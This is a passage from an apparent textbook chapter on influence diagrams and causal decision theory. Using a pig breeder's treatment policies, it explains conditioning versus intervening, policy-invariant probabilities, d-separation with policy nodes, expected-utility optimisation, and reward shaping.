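Once we have a joint distribution, "the probability that the pig was ill at the visit, if it gets an injection" can mean two things. It can mean the probability of illness among the pigs that the breeder chooses to treat. Under "direct", the breeder treats 0.17 of all pigs, and 0.08 of all pigs are both ill at the visit and treated, so this probability is 0.08/0.17, or about 0.47. It can also mean the probability that the pig was ill if someone makes sure it gets an injection whatever its test result. This probability is 0.1, because an injection cannot change whether the pig was ill beforehand.

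The formulas show where the difference comes from:

P_π(h₁, D = treat) = Σ P(h₁) × P(t | h₁) × π(treat | t)

The sum is over the test results t. To condition on treatment, we divide the sum by the overall probability of treatment. The decision rule weights each test result by π(treat | t), and "direct" puts all the weight on positive tests, which ill pigs are more likely to get. Intervening on treatment removes this weight.

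The weighting also distorts the apparent effect of the drug. Treating every pig would reduce the rate of illness from 27% to 14%, but the injection looks harmful under "direct" because 29% of treated pigs are ill at sale, compared with 22% of untreated ones. The table below gives the same figures for other policies.

| Policy | Ill at visit, given treated | Ill at sale, given treated | Ill at sale, given untreated |
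|---|---|---|---|
| never | undefined | undefined | 0.27 |
| always | 0.10 | 0.14 | undefined |
| direct | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| reverse | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 after positive, 0.2 after negative | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| fair coin | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| *intervening instead* | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.27 |

The pigs and the drug are the same in every row. The drug looks far better than it is under "reverse" because the untreated pigs are the ones that tested positive. The coin toss gives the same answers as intervening because a pig's chance of treatment doesn't depend on its test result, which is why randomised trials work. Decision theorists disagree about whether conditional or interventional probabilities should guide a choice, but a breeder who read the "direct" row as the effect of the drug would stop using a drug that works.

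Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, construct a more extreme reversal. A clinic has two treatments, and its physicians give the better one only to the oldest fifth of patients, none of whom recover. If the better treatment would cure 40% of all patients and the other treatment would cure 30%, the recorded recovery rates are 0% for the better treatment and 37.5% for the other.

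The gap can also appear in the decision-maker's own utility. In a job-market game that Hammond and colleagues analyse, a worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy. Going to university lowers a hard worker's utility by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2, and getting a job raises either's by 5. In one equilibrium, only hard workers go to university, and the firm hires everyone who does. A worker seen at university therefore has an expected utility of 5 − 1 = 4. If someone sends the worker there without the firm knowing, the worker is still equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, so the expected utility is 5 − 1.5 = 3.5.

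For a single decision, the gap disappears once we also condition on everything the decision-maker observed. For any other variables Y, the factorisation gives

P_π(y, pa_D, d) = π(d | pa_D) × P(y, pa_D | do(d))

With pa_D and d fixed, the factor π(d | pa_D) is a constant. It cancels when we divide by P_π(pa_D, d), which leaves

P_π(y | pa_D, d) = P(y | pa_D, do(d))

For example, among pigs that test positive, the probability of being ill at sale is 0.29 with treatment, whether we condition on the treatment or impose it.

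The cancellation requires π(d | pa_D) to be positive. Under "direct", every pig that tests positive is treated, so the conditional probability for untreated positive pigs is undefined, even though the model still gives 0.53 for do(leave). *WhatIf* (2026) proves a similar result for robots that act on a recorded history, and warns that a deterministic policy provides no evidence about the actions it never takes. A breeder who had followed "direct" for years would have no records of what happens to positive pigs without an injection.

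The result also requires the diagram to include everything that influenced the decision. In another example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a shop manager's restocking decisions depend on the stock level and on unrecorded operating errors, which also affect profit. When the shelves are empty and the manager chooses not to restock, the shop makes a profit 10% of the time. If someone imposes that decision when the shelves are empty, the shop makes a profit 82% of the time. Conditioning on the stock level does not remove the difference, because the manager's choice still carries information about the errors. Once software makes the decision using only the stock level, both figures are 82%.

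## Which probabilities are the same under every policy

A breeder who switches from "never" to "always" cuts the share of pigs that are ill at sale from 27% to 14%. The share that were ill at the visit stays at 10%, because the injection comes too late to change it. A probability that has the same value under every policy, like this one, is policy-invariant. The graph alone is often enough to identify such probabilities.

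### Variables that no decision reaches

Let N be the set of variables that descend from no decision. The main result is that their joint distribution is policy-invariant, and that it equals the product of their own tables:

P_π(n) = ∏ P(v | pa_V), where V runs over N

A decision counts as its own descendant here, so N contains no decisions. Without that convention the result would be false, because the breeder can choose any probability from 0 to 1 for D = treat.

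Every parent of a variable in N is also in N, because if a parent descended from a decision, its child would too. We can therefore list the variables so that parents come before children and all of N comes before everything else. In this order, the joint distribution is a product in which the tables of N come first and all the decision rules come later. We then sum over the variables outside N, starting with the last on the list. As before, each sum removes one factor, because rows add up to 1. This removes every decision rule and leaves the product of the tables of N, which does not depend on the policy.

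In the pig problem, N consists of H₁ and T. Leaving out the utilities, and summing first over h₂ and then over d, the argument fits on one line:

Σ P(h₁) × P(t | h₁) × π(d | t) × P(h₂ | h₁, d) = P(h₁) × P(t | h₁) × Σ π(d | t) = P(h₁) × P(t | h₁)

For example, a pig is ill at the visit and tests positive with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The two rows for such pigs in the earlier table for "direct" give the same total, 0.040 + 0.040 = 0.08.

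Since the whole joint distribution is invariant, so is anything we can compute from it. Under every policy, 17% of pigs test positive and 47% of those are ill. When there is only one decision, its observations always belong to N, because an arrow from a descendant of D into D would create a cycle. Before choosing a rule, the breeder can therefore work out how often each context will arise and how likely a pig in that context is to be currently ill.

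Fox (2024), in *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*, uses this fact to isolate what one decision rule contributes to the distribution of a utility variable:

P_π(u) = Σ P(u | d, pa_D) × π(d | pa_D) × P(pa_D)

The sum runs over the options d and the contexts pa_D. D's own rule appears only in the middle factor. The same formula works for the pig's health at sale. If the breeder treats with probability p after a positive test and q after a negative one, it simplifies to

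P_π(H₂ = ill) = 0.27 − 0.041p − 0.089q

The three numbers are the same under every policy, so the breeder has influence only through p and q. "Always" sets both to 1 and gives 0.14, while "direct" sets p to 1 and q to 0 and gives 0.229.

The graph alone guarantees an invariant marginal probability only for the variables in N. Suppose X descends from D, both are yes-or-no variables, and each variable after D on some directed path from D to X copies the one before it. Then X always equals D, so the decision-maker can give X any probability. Other probability tables might make X invariant, but checking this requires looking at their numbers.

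With several decisions, N can be small. In the three-month pig problem it contains only the first month's health and test result, because the first injection can affect everything that comes later. If the breeder never treats in month 1, 27% of pigs are ill in month 2 and about 29% test positive, compared with 14% and about 20% if the breeder always treats. But the proof also works for one decision at a time. When two policies differ only in the rule for month 3, we can regard the rules for months 1 and 2 as fixed tables. Everything that does not descend from the third decision, including all three test results and the first two injections, then has the same joint distribution under both policies.

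This assumes that a new policy leaves the other tables unchanged. Zhang (2008), in *Causal Reasoning with Ancestral Graphs*, calls an intervention with this property "local" and gives an example in which the direction of an arrow matters. The networks X → Y → Z and X ← Y → Z can fit the same records. If someone sets X to x, the first network predicts that Y will have the distribution it had in past cases where X happened to equal x, while the second predicts that Y will keep its ordinary distribution. A modeller who draws an arrow backwards will therefore get the wrong list of invariant probabilities, and more records of the same kind will not usually expose the mistake. Locality fails if something responds to the policy itself. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) analyses problems in which a predictor does this.

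### A second proof, with a policy node

The same result follows from d-separation if we represent the contents of a variable's table as a dummy variable and make it an extra parent of that variable. Geiger, Verma and Pearl (2013) introduced this device in *d-Separation* to save experts' time. An analyst who builds a network by interviewing an expert can use it to find out which tables a particular calculation needs. If the dummy variable is independent of the calculation's answer, the analyst doesn't have to ask the expert for that table.

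A policy node for a decision D is an extra parent Π of D. Π has no parents of its own, and its value is the decision rule that the decision-maker uses. Given Π = π, the conditional probability table for D is π(d | pa_D).

```
Π ────> D <─ ─ ─ T <──── H₁
         \              /
          └───> H₂ <───┘
```

Every path out of Π begins with Π → D. If it then goes backwards to one of D's observations, two arrows meet at D, making D a collider, which blocks the path as long as we know neither D nor any of its descendants. If it goes forwards, it passes through descendants of D until it either ends at one or turns round. The turning point is also a collider and blocks the path in the same way. So when we know nothing, no active path leads from Π to any variable in N.

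The pig diagram contains both kinds of blocked path. The path Π → D ← T ← H₁ has a collider at the decision, D, and the path Π → D → H₂ ← H₁ has one at the pig's later health, H₂.

It follows that N is independent of Π. Take any two policies and let a coin toss determine which one Π equals. Conditional on Π = π, the variables have the joint distribution P_π, so independence means that both policies give N the same distribution. The two policies were arbitrary, so N has the same distribution under every policy.

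A diagram with several decisions needs a policy node for each one. Van Merwijk and colleagues call the enlarged graph the "mapping extension" and use it to define solubility, a condition on the order in which one can optimise decisions. The proof by summation is more elementary, because it needs only the fact that rows add up to 1, but the policy node also works for conditional probabilities, where the sums become complicated.

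### Tables, marginals and conditionals

The theorem differs from the earlier result that a non-decision variable's table gives its distribution given its parents under every policy. The earlier result also holds for variables downstream of a decision. For example, half of the ill pigs that get an injection are still ill at sale, whether the breeder injects every pig or only those that test positive. But the result requires conditioning on all the parents. Among all pigs that were ill at the visit, 90% are still ill at sale under "never", 50% under "always" and 58% under "direct", because the policy determines how many of them get an injection.

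The probability of a variable in N remains the same under every policy if we learn only about other variables in N. If we learn the value of a decision, or of something downstream of one, the probability may depend on the policy. The table below gives examples for the four deterministic rules.

| Probability | never | always | direct | reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill at sale, given ill at visit and untreated | 0.90 | undefined | 0.90 | 0.90 |
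| Ill at visit | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Ill at visit, given a positive test | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Ill at visit, given ill at sale | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Ill at visit, given healthy at sale | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Ill at sale | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

Under "always" there are no untreated pigs, so the invariance of the 0.90 extends only to policies that leave some ill pigs untreated.

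Illness at sale is weaker evidence of earlier illness under "direct" than under "never" or "always". Suppose a herd has 1,000 pigs, of which 100 are ill at the visit. "Never" leaves 270 pigs ill at sale, of which 90 were already ill at the visit. "Always" leaves 140, of which 50 were. Under "direct", 80 of the 100 ill pigs get an injection but only 90 of the 900 healthy ones do, so the policy clears up many old cases and prevents few new ones. It leaves 229 pigs ill at sale, of which only 58 were ill at the visit. A slaughterhouse inspector who wants to judge how long a diseased pig has been ill therefore needs to know how the breeder decides which pigs to treat.

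In Bayes' rule, the policy enters through the likelihood and not the prior:

P_π(h₁ | h₂) = P(h₁) × P_π(h₂ | h₁) / P_π(h₂)

The prior P(h₁) is the same under every policy. A policy can change the conditional probabilities of h₁, but they must still average out to the prior. Under "direct", 5.8% of all pigs are ill on both dates and 4.2% are ill at the visit but healthy at sale, which adds up to the prior of 10%.

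Published statements of the result differ in scope. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues state it for marginals. If no variable in a set X descends from the decision, the probability that X = x does not depend on the policy, so they drop π from the notation. Friedl and colleagues state the result for conditional distributions. If a variable does not descend from any decision, its distribution given its parents is the same under every policy. The restriction to such variables is unnecessary here, because the tables of chance variables downstream of a decision are also the same under every policy, and Lauritzen and Nilsson state the result for all chance variables. A reader of Friedl and colleagues' narrower version might wrongly conclude that the table for H₂ depends on the policy. The restriction does matter for marginals, and the result for marginals can be derived from Friedl and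 colleagues' version by multiplying the tables of all the variables in N.

Their later definitions need the result for joint distributions. They call a variable "knowable" at a decision if the decision-maker's observations always determine its value with probability 1, and they write this probability without mentioning a policy. That is legitimate if the variable and the observations all belong to N. In one of their examples, a football referee must decide whether a player was offside after hearing from the linesmen. The probability that the player was offside, given the linesmen's report, is the same however the referee makes the call. The probability given the call depends on how the referee makes it, because a referee who ignores the linesmen makes calls that reveal nothing about where the player stood. The definition would also need a policy if the variable were downstream of a decision.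 For example, a pig that tests positive has a probability of 0.29 of being ill at sale under "direct" and 0.53 under "never".

### A test for any conditional probability

Policy nodes give a general test for whether the probability of X given Z is policy-invariant. We add a policy node to each decision and check whether Z d-separates X from all of these policy nodes. If it does, the probability is the same under every policy that gives Z = z a positive probability. Here is the test applied to the pig.

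| Probability of | Given | Active path from the policy node | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H₂ | H₁, D | none | yes |
| H₂ | T, D | none | yes |
| H₂ | D | Π → D ← T ← H₁ → H₂ | no |
| H₁ | H₂ | Π → D → H₂ ← H₁ | no |
| H₁ | T, H₂ | Π → D → H₂ ← H₁ | no |
| H₁ | T, D, H₂ | none | yes |

A probability that depends on the policy can differ only slightly between policies. Among pigs that test positive and are ill at sale, the share that were already ill at the visit is 0.82 if the breeder treats after a positive test and 0.80 if the breeder does not.

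The rows that include both T and D illustrate a general pattern. Once we know a decision and all its observations, nothing else in the diagram depends on that decision's rule, however much more we learn. A path from the policy node that leaves D along an outgoing arrow is blocked at D, because D is the middle of a chain and we know its value. A path that leaves D along an incoming arrow is blocked at one of the observations, because the observation is the middle of a chain or a fork and we know its value too. This is the same cancellation that made conditioning and intervening agree in the previous section.

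If farms have different policies but the same tables, the distribution of everything else given the test result and the treatment is the same on every farm. An analyst can therefore combine the farms' records if they include both the test result and the treatment. If the records show only which pigs were ill at sale, the analyst cannot combine them to estimate how many of those pigs were ill earlier.

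The test is quick even for large diagrams. Geiger and colleagues give an algorithm for d-separation whose running time is at most proportional to the number of arrows. Shachter (2013), in *Bayes-Ball*, gives another that runs in linear time, and calls the distributions one must specify to answer a question "requisite information". Adding a dummy parent to every variable, not just to the decisions, identifies all the tables needed to answer a question. For the probability that a pig with a positive test is ill, these are the tables for H₁ and T, so the vet can calculate that probability without knowing whether the drug works or what the breeder plans to do.

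No test that ignores the numbers in the tables can do better than this one. *On the Logic of Causal Models* (2013) makes this point about Shachter's earlier method for finding the necessary tables, and Fox states it as an equivalence. Changing a table can change the answer, for some choice of the other tables, if and only if its dummy parent is not d-separated from X given Z.

### Descendants that stay the same

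MacDermott and colleagues describe an intervention as changing the distributions of downstream variables but not those of upstream variables. A downstream distribution may change, but it doesn't have to. If the drug were only salt water, H₂ would still descend from D in the graph as drawn, but its probability would be the same under every policy.

A drug that works can also leave the total number of pigs ill at sale unchanged. For example, a drug might halve an ill pig's risk of being ill at sale, from 0.9 to 0.45, but raise a healthy pig's risk from 0.2 to 0.25. In a herd of 100 ill and 900 healthy pigs, 90 + 180 = 270 would be ill at sale if none were injected, and 45 + 225 = 270 if all were.

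It would be wrong to conclude from this that the policy makes no difference. With the new drug, the formula for illness at sale becomes

P_π(H₂ = ill) = 0.27 − 0.0315p + 0.0315q

"Always" and "never" both give 0.27, but "direct" gives 0.2385 and "reverse" gives 0.3015. The test lets the breeder aim the drug at the pigs that benefit. Comparing only the policies that ignore the observations is therefore not enough to establish that a probability is policy-invariant.

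If the breeder cannot see the test result, the diagram has no arrow from T to D. Then p and q must be equal, so the last two terms cancel and H₂ is policy-invariant at 0.27. The graphical test does not detect this invariance because the path Π → D → H₂ is still active. The invariance results from a coincidence in the numbers and would disappear if the drug were slightly stronger.

H₂ still differs from the variables in N, whose joint distribution is invariant. Its marginal probability is invariant, but its joint distribution with H₁ depends on the policy. The probability that a pig is ill on both dates is 0.09 if the breeder never treats and 0.045 if the breeder always does. So among pigs that are ill at sale, the share that were also ill on the earlier date is a third if the breeder never treats and a sixth if the breeder always does.

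### The same value in every individual case

The imaginary drug also shows that a probability can stay the same while the outcomes for individual pigs change. If the breeder treats all 1,000 pigs instead of none, at least 45 pigs that would have been ill at sale are healthy, and at least 45 others become ill who would otherwise have been healthy.

Heckerman and Shachter, in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, have a term for the stronger property that such a variable lacks. They start from the idea, due to the statistician Leonard Savage, of a "state of the world" that settles everything except the decision-maker's choice. Once we fix the state s and the choice d, each variable has a definite value X(s, d). The variable X is unresponsive to the decision if

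X(s, d) = X(s, d′) for every possible state s and every pair of choices d and d′

A variable is unresponsive to a decision if only the state determines its value, and responsive otherwise. An unresponsive variable is provably probabilistically independent of the decision, because the choice carries no information about the state.

The earlier bet on a fair coin shows that the converse fails. Winning is responsive to my call, yet its probability is one half whatever I call. A trial in which I called heads or tails at random would therefore show no difference in how often I won with each call.

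In a structural model, where the noise serves as the state of the world, variables in N also have the stronger property. Once all the noise values are fixed, we can compute the variables in order, starting with those that have no parents. Each variable in N depends only on its own noise and its parents, which are also in N, so we never use the policy to compute it. In the model with the ten-sided dice, a pig whose first roll is 1 is ill at the visit whether the breeder's rule is "never", "direct" or anything else.

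Heckerman and Shachter conclude that a decision-maker cannot observe a responsive variable before choosing, because the variable is to some degree under the decision-maker's control. They illustrate this with Savage's example of a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide whether to add a sixth that may be bad. Before deciding, the cook can count the eggs in the bowl but not the eggs in the finished omelette, which is a different variable. The pig's health at the visit and its health at sale need separate nodes for the same reason.

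Someone choosing a policy can ignore the difference between the two properties, because expected utility depends only on probabilities. Heckerman and Shachter agree that an ordinary influence diagram is adequate for making decisions. But anyone who asks whether a different choice would have saved this particular pig needs to know about responsiveness. Since no trial can settle such counterfactual questions, Heckerman and Shachter rely on the decision-maker's judgement, and report that in their experience people are comfortable answering them. That is plausible for a coin toss, but it is harder to see how a breeder could judge which of the recovered pigs would have recovered without the drug.

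The stronger property no longer guarantees the weaker one once we add conditions. In another of Heckerman and Shachter's examples, a doctor recommends for or against a treatment, and the patient either takes it or does not, and is either cured or not. The recommendation affects the cure only by affecting whether the patient takes the treatment. They say that the cure is unresponsive to the recommendation "in states limited by" taking the treatment, meaning that if two recommendations would lead a given patient to do the same thing, they would also lead to the same outcome.

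The probability of a cure among patients who take the treatment can still depend on the policy. Suppose that half of the patients follow the doctor's advice and recover only if they take the treatment, while the other half always take it and never recover. If the doctor always recommends the treatment, everyone takes it and half of them are cured. If the doctor always advises against it, only the second half take it, and none of them are cured. The policy changes which patients take the treatment, but not its effect on any of them. In the graph, the patient's type is a common cause of taking the treatment and being cured, so conditioning on taking it opens a path from the policy node through the type to the cure. Conditioning on the type as well closes that path and makes the probability policy-invariant.

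## Expected utility and the comparison of policies

Each policy gives the pig problem a different joint distribution. To rank the policies, we reduce each distribution to a single number, the expected utility:

EU(π) = Σ P_π(v) × U(v)

The sum runs over all full assignments v, and U(v) is the total of the utility variables in v. For the breeder, expected utility is the average income per pig after paying for injections. A policy is optimal if no available policy has a higher expected utility. Everitt and colleagues call a policy's expected utility its "value", a term from reinforcement learning.

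### The four policies compared

The breeder's total depends only on the treatment and the pig's health at sale, so it has four possible values. A healthy pig brings in 1000 kroner untreated and 900 treated, while an ill pig brings in 300 untreated and 200 treated. The table gives the probability of each outcome.

| Policy | Treated, ill (200) | Treated, healthy (900) | Untreated, ill (300) | Untreated, healthy (1000) | Expected utility | Regret |
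|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | 0 | 0 | 0.270 | 0.730 | 811.0 | 11.7 |
| always | 0.140 | 0.860 | 0 | 0 | 802.0 | 20.7 |
| direct | 0.049 | 0.121 | 0.180 | 0.650 | 822.7 | 0 |
| reverse | 0.091 | 0.739 | 0.090 | 0.080 | 790.3 | 32.4 |

For "direct", for example, the sum is 0.049 × 200 + 0.121 × 900 + 0.180 × 300 + 0.650 × 1000 = 822.7.

"Always" leaves the fewest pigs ill at sale but ranks third in expected utility. Compared with "never", it costs 100 kroner more per pig and prevents illness in 13% of pigs. Each case prevented adds 700 kroner, the difference between the two sale prices, so the average sale price rises by 91 kroner, which is less than the added cost. "Direct" costs an average of 17 kroner per pig and raises the average sale price by 28.7 kroner.

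The last column shows what Richens and Everitt call regret, the expected utility of an optimal policy minus that of the given policy. Regret is an average, so it doesn't measure the outcome for a particular pig. "Direct" has zero regret even though 229 of every 1,000 pigs are ill at sale. Regret also depends on which policies are available. If the breeder could not see the test result, "direct" would not be an option, and "never" would have zero regret.

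### One term for each context

We found the best of the four rules by evaluating all of them, but there is a shorter way. In the formula for expected utility, the policy appears only through the factor π(d | pa_D), and everything else comes from the given tables. With a single decision, we can therefore group the assignments by context and option:

EU(π) = Σ π(d | pa_D) × W(pa_D, d)

The weight W(pa_D, d) is the product of the given tables and the total utility, summed over all variables except D and its observations. It equals the probability of the context pa_D times the expected utility of imposing option d in that context. Here are the breeder's four weights.

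| Context | Probability | W, treat | W, leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive test | 0.17 | 118.7 | 107.0 |
| negative test | 0.83 | 683.3 | 704.0 |

A deterministic rule picks one weight from each row, and its expected utility is their sum. "Direct" picks 118.7 and 704.0, which again gives 822.7. If the breeder treats with probability p after a positive test and q after a negative one, the formula becomes

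EU = 811 + 11.7p − 20.7q

This is linear in p and q. It increases with p and decreases with q, whatever the value of the other. The rule from the earlier table, with p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, earns about 817.4 kroner, compared with 806.5 for tossing a fair coin.

Lauritzen and Nilsson prove the general result as a lemma. For a single decision, it says that a rule is optimal if and only if, in every context, it gives positive probability only to options with the highest W. The proof is short. The probabilities in one row of a decision rule add up to 1, so the row contributes a weighted average of its W values, which cannot exceed the largest of them. All the rows can reach their largest values together, because the decision-maker can fill in each row without regard to the others. (If two options tie, or a context has probability zero, more than one rule is optimal.)

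The breeder can therefore decide in advance or wait for the test result. Dividing a row of W by the probability of its context gives the expected utility of each option once the result is known. For a pig that tests positive, this is about 698 kroner with treatment and 629 without. For a pig that tests negative, it is about 823 with treatment and 848 without. The division does not change which option in a row has the larger value, so both ways of deciding lead to "direct".

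The lemma also greatly reduces the work of comparing policies, because a decision with k options and m contexts has only k × m weights. Two options and five yes-or-no observations give 64 weights, compared with about 4.3 billion deterministic rules.

In the umbrella problem that *Sequential Decisions* solves, it rains with probability 0.3, and the utilities are 100 for leaving the umbrella at home on a dry day, 70 for having it in the rain, 20 for carrying it on a dry day and 0 for getting wet.

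| Forecast | W, take it | W, leave it |
|---|---|---|
| sunny | 12.95 | 49 |
| cloudy | 8.05 | 14 |
| rainy | 14 | 7 |

The best policy is to take the umbrella only when the forecast is rainy, and its expected utility is 49 + 14 + 14 = 77. Finding this policy did not require evaluating the other seven.

### How the best rule depends on the cost of treatment

Whether to treat a pig depends on how much the injection raises its expected sale price. Illness lowers the price by 700 kroner. After a positive test, treatment lowers the probability of illness at sale from 0.53 to 0.29, which is worth 28.7/0.17, or about 169 kroner. After a negative test, treatment lowers the probability only from 0.22 to 0.11, which is worth 62.3/0.83, or about 75 kroner. The breeder should treat if the injection costs less than the amount for the test result observed.

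| Policy | Expected utility at cost c | c = 50 | c = 100 | c = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | 811 | 811.0 | 811.0 | 811.0 |
| always | 902 − c | 852.0 | 802.0 | 702.0 |
| direct | 839.7 − 0.17c | 831.2 | 822.7 | 805.7 |
| reverse | 873.3 − 0.83c | 831.8 | 790.3 | 707.3 |

"Always" is best when treatment costs less than about 75 kroner, "direct" between 75 and 169, and "never" above 169. "Reverse" is never best, because no cost is both low enough to justify treating the pigs that test negative and high enough to rule out treating those that test positive. But it beats "direct" at 50 kroner, because treating the many pigs that test negative is worthwhile at that price.

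The same figures show what the test is worth. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an "observation incentive" for a variable if the best achievable expected utility is higher with an information link from that variable than without one. When an injection costs 100 kroner, as it does here, a breeder who cannot see the test result can expect to earn at most 811 kroner per pig, so the result is worth 11.7 kroner per pig. The result is worth most, about 13.2 kroner, when an injection costs 91 kroner, the price at which a breeder without the test would be indifferent between treating every pig and treating none. If an injection costs less than 75 or more than 169 kroner, the result is worth nothing because the breeder would do the same thing after either result.

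### Why some deterministic policy is always optimal

With one decision, the lemma implies that choosing an option with the highest W in each context is a deterministic optimal policy. The square of decision rules described earlier also illustrates this. Expected utility is a tilted plane above the square, so its highest point is at a corner, or along an edge if there is a tie. The argument assumes a finite number of options. With infinitely many, there may be no best choice, for example if the task is to name the largest number below 1.

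It also assumes that the decision-maker may choose each row freely. Suppose the breeder has only enough of the drug for 10% of the herd. "Never" is then the only deterministic rule within the limit, because even "direct" treats 17% of the pigs. But the breeder can do better by treating a random 59% of the pigs that test positive, which uses the whole supply and earns about 817.9 kroner per pig. The rows can no longer be chosen independently, because a dose used in one context is unavailable in the other, and the limit excludes the corner of the square where the unrestricted optimum lies. Terho and colleagues' optimisation method allows limits on the probability of an outcome but considers only deterministic policies, so with this limit it would return "never".

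With several decisions and no such limits, a deterministic optimum still exists, but expected utility is no longer linear in the whole policy. Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon (2011), in *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams*, describe a game in which players in separate rooms take turns to add a ball to an urn or remove one, without knowing what it contains. The urn holds at most two balls, and trying to remove a ball from an empty urn puts two in. The players win if the urn ends up empty. Suppose there are two players and the urn starts empty. They win only if the first adds a ball and the second removes it. If they add a ball with probabilities a and b, their probability of winning is

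a × (1 − b)

This expression contains the product of a and b, so the best choice for one player can depend on what the other does. But if we hold either number fixed, the expression is linear in the other. The same is true of any diagram, because once we fix the rules at all the other decisions, those decisions become chance variables and the lemma applies to the one that remains.

We can therefore replace stochastic rules one at a time. Suppose both players decide by tossing a coin, so they win a quarter of the time. If the first player keeps tossing a coin, the second does best by always removing a ball, which raises the probability of winning to a half. The first player then does best by always adding a ball, and they win every time.

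In general, each replacement swaps a stochastic rule for a deterministic one without lowering expected utility. After one replacement per decision, the whole policy is deterministic and does at least as well as the original. It may still not be the best policy, because improving it may require changing several rules together. But there are finitely many deterministic policies, so one of them has the highest expected utility among them. No stochastic policy can beat it, since every stochastic policy has a deterministic one that does at least as well. Mauá and colleagues can therefore restrict their search to deterministic policies.

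### What leaves the ranking unchanged

The best policy stays the same if the breeder counts in euros instead of kroner, or subtracts a fixed rent from the income on each pig. More generally, replacing the total utility U with aU + b, where a is positive, changes the expected utility of every policy from EU to a × EU + b. This preserves the order of the policies and multiplies every regret by a. Terho and colleagues can therefore assume that every utility is positive, which their optimisation method requires. In the pig example, it would be enough to add 101 kroner to U₁, so that treating the pig has utility 1 and leaving it untreated has utility 101.

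The factor a must be the same for all the utility variables. If someone entered the price of the injection in euros, as 13, and the sale price in kroner, the model would treat the injection as costing 13 kroner, and "always" would be the optimal policy in the model.

Other increasing transformations can also change the ranking. Suppose the breeder is risk-averse and has utility √x for an income of x kroner, so that each additional krone matters less than the last. The order of the four possible incomes is unchanged, but the expected utilities are now 28.00 for "direct", 27.78 for "always", 27.76 for "never" and 27.55 for "reverse". "Always" now ranks above "never" because it leaves fewer pigs ill and the worst incomes count for more than before.

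We can also remove any utility variable that is not downstream of a decision. The policy does not affect its distribution, so it adds the same amount to the expected utility of every policy. For example, a grant of 500 kroner for each pig that is ill at the visit would add 50 kroner to each of the four averages. Everitt and colleagues ignore such utilities when they work out which observations could be useful. With several decisions, we can do this for each decision separately. The cost of the month 1 injection matters when choosing the rule for month 1 but not the rule for month 3.

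Even when every utility variable is downstream of a decision, part of their sum may be unaffected by it. Suppose the breeder's accountant records each pig's value at the visit as 400 kroner if it is ill and 900 if it is healthy, then calculates profit as the sale price minus the recorded value and the cost of any injection. The average recorded value is 0.1 × 400 + 0.9 × 900 = 850 kroner, so all four policies now appear to lose money. "Direct" loses 27.3 kroner per pig, "never" 39, "always" 48 and "reverse" 59.7. The differences between the policies are unchanged.

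In the three-month problem, the accountant might revalue the pig every month and enter the change as a gain or loss. Earlier injections affect the later entries, but in the total each intermediate valuation is added once and subtracted once, so only the first valuation remains, and no injection can affect it.

Reinforcement learning researchers call this potential shaping. They choose a function Φ that gives each state a number, and replace the reward for moving from state s to state s′ with

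R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is a discount factor that reduces the weight of later rewards. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains why this leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Over a whole run, the added terms cancel except for Φ at the first and last states. The last term vanishes if the process continues forever, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. In a process that ends, *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) sets Φ to zero at the final states, just as the accountant removes the pig from the books when it is sold. The first term is the same for every policy, because a policy cannot affect the initial state.

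In that argument, the policies being compared start from the same distribution of initial states. For infinite processes, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proves that potential shaping is guaranteed to preserve the ranking only under this condition. For example, if 30% of the pigs on a second farm are ill at the visit, their average recorded value is 750 kroner instead of the first farm's 850. With the same average income, the second farm would report 100 kroner more profit per pig. The accountant's figures can be used to compare two policies on one farm, but they are misleading for comparing the two farms' incomes.

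### Why the utilities are added together

The breeder's two utility variables are both amounts of money, so it is natural to add them. Doing so also simplifies the calculation, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when the terms are correlated:

EU(π) = 1000 − 700 × P_π(H₂ = ill) − 100 × P_π(D = treat)

We need only the probability of illness and the probability of treatment, not their joint distribution. The utility tables are also smaller. If utility depends on ten yes-or-no variables, a single table has 1,024 entries, while ten separate tables, one per variable, have 20 in total.

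Adding utilities nevertheless assumes something about what the decision-maker wants. The risk-averse breeder's utility is the square root of the total income, which is not a sum of one function of the treatment and another of the pig's health. The diagram can still represent this breeder using a single utility variable with parents D and H₂. So requiring utilities to be added does not exclude any preferences over the variables in the diagram, but it may require larger tables.

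On the usual view, whether to split the utility into a sum depends only on the decision-maker's preferences. Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, argues that causal knowledge should also constrain the choice, and that users of influence diagrams often assume a sum merely for convenience. Vassend proposes that once we know a variable's direct effects, its additional value should not depend on any other variables except its causes. For example, if we know whether an antibiotic relieved a patient's symptoms and whether it caused an adverse reaction, a risk factor for that reaction should make no difference to how we value having given the drug.

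The principle requires the graph to include every shared effect of its variables. Vassend gives the example of someone who values orange juice and a medication independently, then learns that together they cause an unpleasant side effect. Separate utilities for the juice and the medication would not account for this effect. The modeller can still sum the utilities by adding the side effect as a variable with its own utility and with the juice and the medication as its parents.

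In the pig problem, the sum is reasonable if the injection affects the sale price only through the pig's health. If buyers pay less for a pig that has had the drug, D must also be a parent of U₂. Someone who simply dislikes having treated a pig that later falls ill would also need an arrow from D to U₂. Vassend's principle allows this preference because the pig's health at sale is a direct effect of the treatment.

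### Objectives other than expected utility

A breeder worried about bad outcomes might instead look at the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which is the mean utility in the worst fraction α of the distribution, for a chosen α. Terho and colleagues' method can maximise CVaR rather than expected utility. With α = 0.2, the ranking of the breeder's policies changes completely.

| Policy | Expected utility | CVaR of the worst fifth |
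|---|---|---|
| never | 811.0 | 300.0 |
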